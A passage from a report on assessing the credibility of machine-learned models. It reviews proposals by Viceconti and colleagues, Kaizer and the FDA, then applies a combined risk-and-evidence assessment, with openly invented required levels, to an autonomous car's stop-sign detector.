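Viceconti and colleagues extend the V&V 40 approach to learned models that predict a continuous quantity. They conclude that it works, but that the evidence supports a learned model only in the conditions in which it was tested. Physical laws determine which inputs matter in a model built from them, whereas developers of a learned model can't be sure that their inputs are sufficient. Two patients with the same recorded values may respond differently because of something nobody recorded, and another hospital may have many more patients like the second one. Viceconti and colleagues therefore propose approving a learned model for a narrow context of use, retesting it periodically and widening the context as evidence accumulates. They concede that many simulations of the body also leave out a great deal and may need the same treatment.

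The example is a learned model that imitates a simulation of hip fractures. It predicts the strain in a thigh bone during a sideways fall. The largest acceptable error is 1,300 microstrain, where one microstrain is a change in length of one part in a million. In a test on a randomly chosen fifth of the data, the largest error was 1,282 microstrain, so the model passed by 18. A larger test might well have included a larger error. The test also compared the model's predictions with the simulation's results, so it measures how well the model imitates the simulation, not how well it predicts strain in real bone.

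The error also varied systematically with the strain, which matters because high strains break bones. Viceconti and colleagues attribute this pattern to the simulation's assumption that bone is linearly elastic, which is less accurate at high strain. But the learned model's training and test values both came from that simulation, so the assumption can't explain why the model and the simulation disagree. A goal that limited only the average and largest errors would be met even if no one explained the pattern.

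Kaizer, in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, starts instead from the conclusion that a model is credible. He works at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and chairs ASME's subcommittee on AI. He states axioms that must hold for any credible model and asks whether a team can reasonably demonstrate each one. This is close to a safety argument in which the axioms are the claims. Kaizer objects that most existing frameworks depend on experience and expert judgement, and so may miss new kinds of error. His own framework avoids this problem only if the axioms are complete, so a reviewer would need to challenge the list as well as the evidence for each axiom.

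The FDA's device centre is considering a third approach for generative AI. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes a discussion paper from August that rates risk by how independently the software acts and by the consequence of relying on a wrong output. These two factors resemble influence and consequence. Exhaustive testing may be impractical for such software, so the centre suggests assessing its competence somewhat as hospitals assess clinicians, first on benchmarks and then in realistic clinical conditions. It also asks whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This makes more sense for software that drafts a letter than for software that acts on a patient, because monitoring may detect a fault only after it has done harm.

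None of these proposals fits the stop-sign detector completely. The methods of Viceconti and colleagues and of Kaizer could apply to the distance in SR3, which is a continuous physical quantity, but not to the label "stop sign". The FDA's two documents cover drugs and medical devices. The practice of setting the required rigour according to the model's influence and the consequence of an error still applies to the detector.

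### A combined assessment of the detector

The assessment below was devised for this report and is not a published method. It sets required levels from influence and consequence, as V&V 40 does, and attaches each level to the evidence for a named claim in a safety argument. All the required levels are invented.

The question of interest is whether the car must stop at the junction ahead. In this context of use, the detector works on UK roads within its operational design domain. Its influence is high because the car has no other source of information about stop signs. The company rates the consequence of a missed sign as high and that of a false detection as medium. SR1 is therefore a high-risk requirement and SR2 a medium-risk one, so the detector needs better evidence for SR1 than for SR2.

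For a high-risk requirement, the company demands level 3 for requirements, data and testing, and level 2 for uncertainty and monitoring. For a medium-risk requirement, each level is one lower. The assessment for SR1 looks like this, with the reached levels taken from the detector's earlier grades:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Required | Reached | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
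| Requirements | A detector that meets MLR1 and MLR2 also meets SR1 | 3 | 1 | Specialists approved MLR1, but a detector can meet it and find the sign in only 92% of frames |
| Data | The frames cover the roads, signs and weather in the operational design domain | 3 | 2 | The roads are German and heavy rain is scarce |
| Testing | The model in the car finds the sign in at least 95% of frames in every important condition | 3 | 2 | Good results on new images, but only informal trials in fog |
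| Uncertainty | The result is still at least 95% at the lower end of its margin of error | 2 | 1 | The lower end is 94.8%, and the true margin is wider |
| Monitoring | The company will notice within a week if its cars overlook more than one sign in 1,000 | 2 | 0 | A plan, but no working checks |

A level grades only the work behind the evidence, so a claim counts as supported only if the level is high enough and the results in the last column favour it. If the testers reached level 3 and found the sign in 92% of frames, the company would have very good evidence against the testing claim.

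The argument shows the manager that the requirements claim is more urgent than monitoring, because the claim is false as it stands. In a plain profile, monitoring would look like the worst problem because it is at 0. The team should rewrite MLR1 before it spends months collecting frames and testing against a score that doesn't guarantee SR1.

### Justifying the set

The author also has to explain why these five claims are enough, and attaches a justification to the step that connects them to SR1:

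- If the requirements claim is true, a model that passes its own tests also meets SR1.
- The data claim makes the test frames a reasonable guide to the road, and the testing claim provides the result.
- The uncertainty claim rules out a lucky pass.
- Monitoring covers conditions that nobody foresaw.
- Level 3 is high enough for the first three kinds of evidence because independent reviewers will have looked for the known ways in which each claim could be false.

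A reviewer can challenge this reasoning. She might point out that all five claims could be true even if some signs appear in both the training and test frames. The author then has to add a sixth claim, that no sign appears in both sets, and give it a required level. A table of levels alone includes no claim that its rows are sufficient, so she would have no such step to challenge.

### Responding to a shortfall

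Data is one level short, and the table shows which claim this weakens. The claim still has reasonable support for dry conditions but not for heavy rain or British street layouts. The team can collect the missing frames. It can also remove heavy rain from the operational design domain, as long as the car can recognise heavy rain and safely stop driving.

The company could also reduce the detector's influence, much as the FDA suggests for drug models. Suppose it adds a map, and the car stops if either the map or the detector shows a sign. The car then misses a sign only if both fail, so the company lowers the risk for SR1 to medium. The required levels drop to 2 for requirements, data and testing, and to 1 for uncertainty and monitoring. Data, testing and uncertainty reach their required levels, although the uncertainty claim still fails because of its result. Requirements and monitoring are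 still one level short.

The map doesn't help with SR2, because the detector can still make the car brake on its own. The map may even add false stops if someone has removed a sign.

The reduction for SR1, like the earlier target of one overlooked sign in 100,000, assumes that the map and the detector fail independently. If the map lacks one sign in 100 and the detector overlooks one in 20 of those, the car overlooks one sign in 2,000, fifty times the target. The company should add a claim that the detector works equally well on signs missing from the map. This claim needs level 3, because the lower levels elsewhere depend on it. Without this requirement, a team could buy a poor map and cut its workload without making the car much safer.

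### Costs and weak points

The method takes more work than either a profile or an argument alone. Three safety requirements with five kinds of evidence each give fifteen grades, although some evidence will serve several requirements. If two assessors needed as long to agree on each grade as the assessors at Sanofi did on each process, about 70 person-minutes, they would spend more than 17 person-hours agreeing on grades, in addition to the time spent reading the evidence. A change in the context of use, such as a higher top speed, means rating the risk again and perhaps raising every required level. A small company may find this too expensive for anything but its most dangerous components.

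The required levels are the weakest part. No records show that detectors with level 3 evidence overlook fewer signs than those with level 2, so the company's choice is a judgement. The justification lets a reviewer dispute that judgement but doesn't make it correct. The grades also don't measure how much doubt remains. If the doubts are added up, 95% confidence that all six claims are true allows an average doubt of only about 0.8% per claim, and level 3 evidence doesn't establish that the doubt is that low.

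The team also has a reason to argue that a false stop is harmless or that the map is excellent, because a lower risk rating means less work. Someone outside the team should rate the influence and the consequence before anyone grades the evidence, and record the reasons.

A grade beside a claim can also make reviewers less careful, because someone who sees "3 required, 3 reached" may not open the test report. To prevent this, reviewers could read the evidence and write down their objections before they see the grades. This takes longer, but otherwise the safety manager may end up with an argument whose claims nobody has checked against the evidence.

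Missing safety requirements are also hard to catch. The detector that takes two seconds to process a frame could satisfy all six claims. The independent hazard analysis at level 3 for requirements might expose the problem, because late braking would probably appear in the trial records.

A company could try the method at little expense on a component it has had to withdraw. Assessors who don't know why it failed would rate the risk, set the required levels and grade the evidence that existed at approval. If they find shortfalls in the evidence for the claim that later proved false, the method has some support. The company should include a few components that worked well, since assessors who find shortfalls everywhere would also find the one related to the failure.
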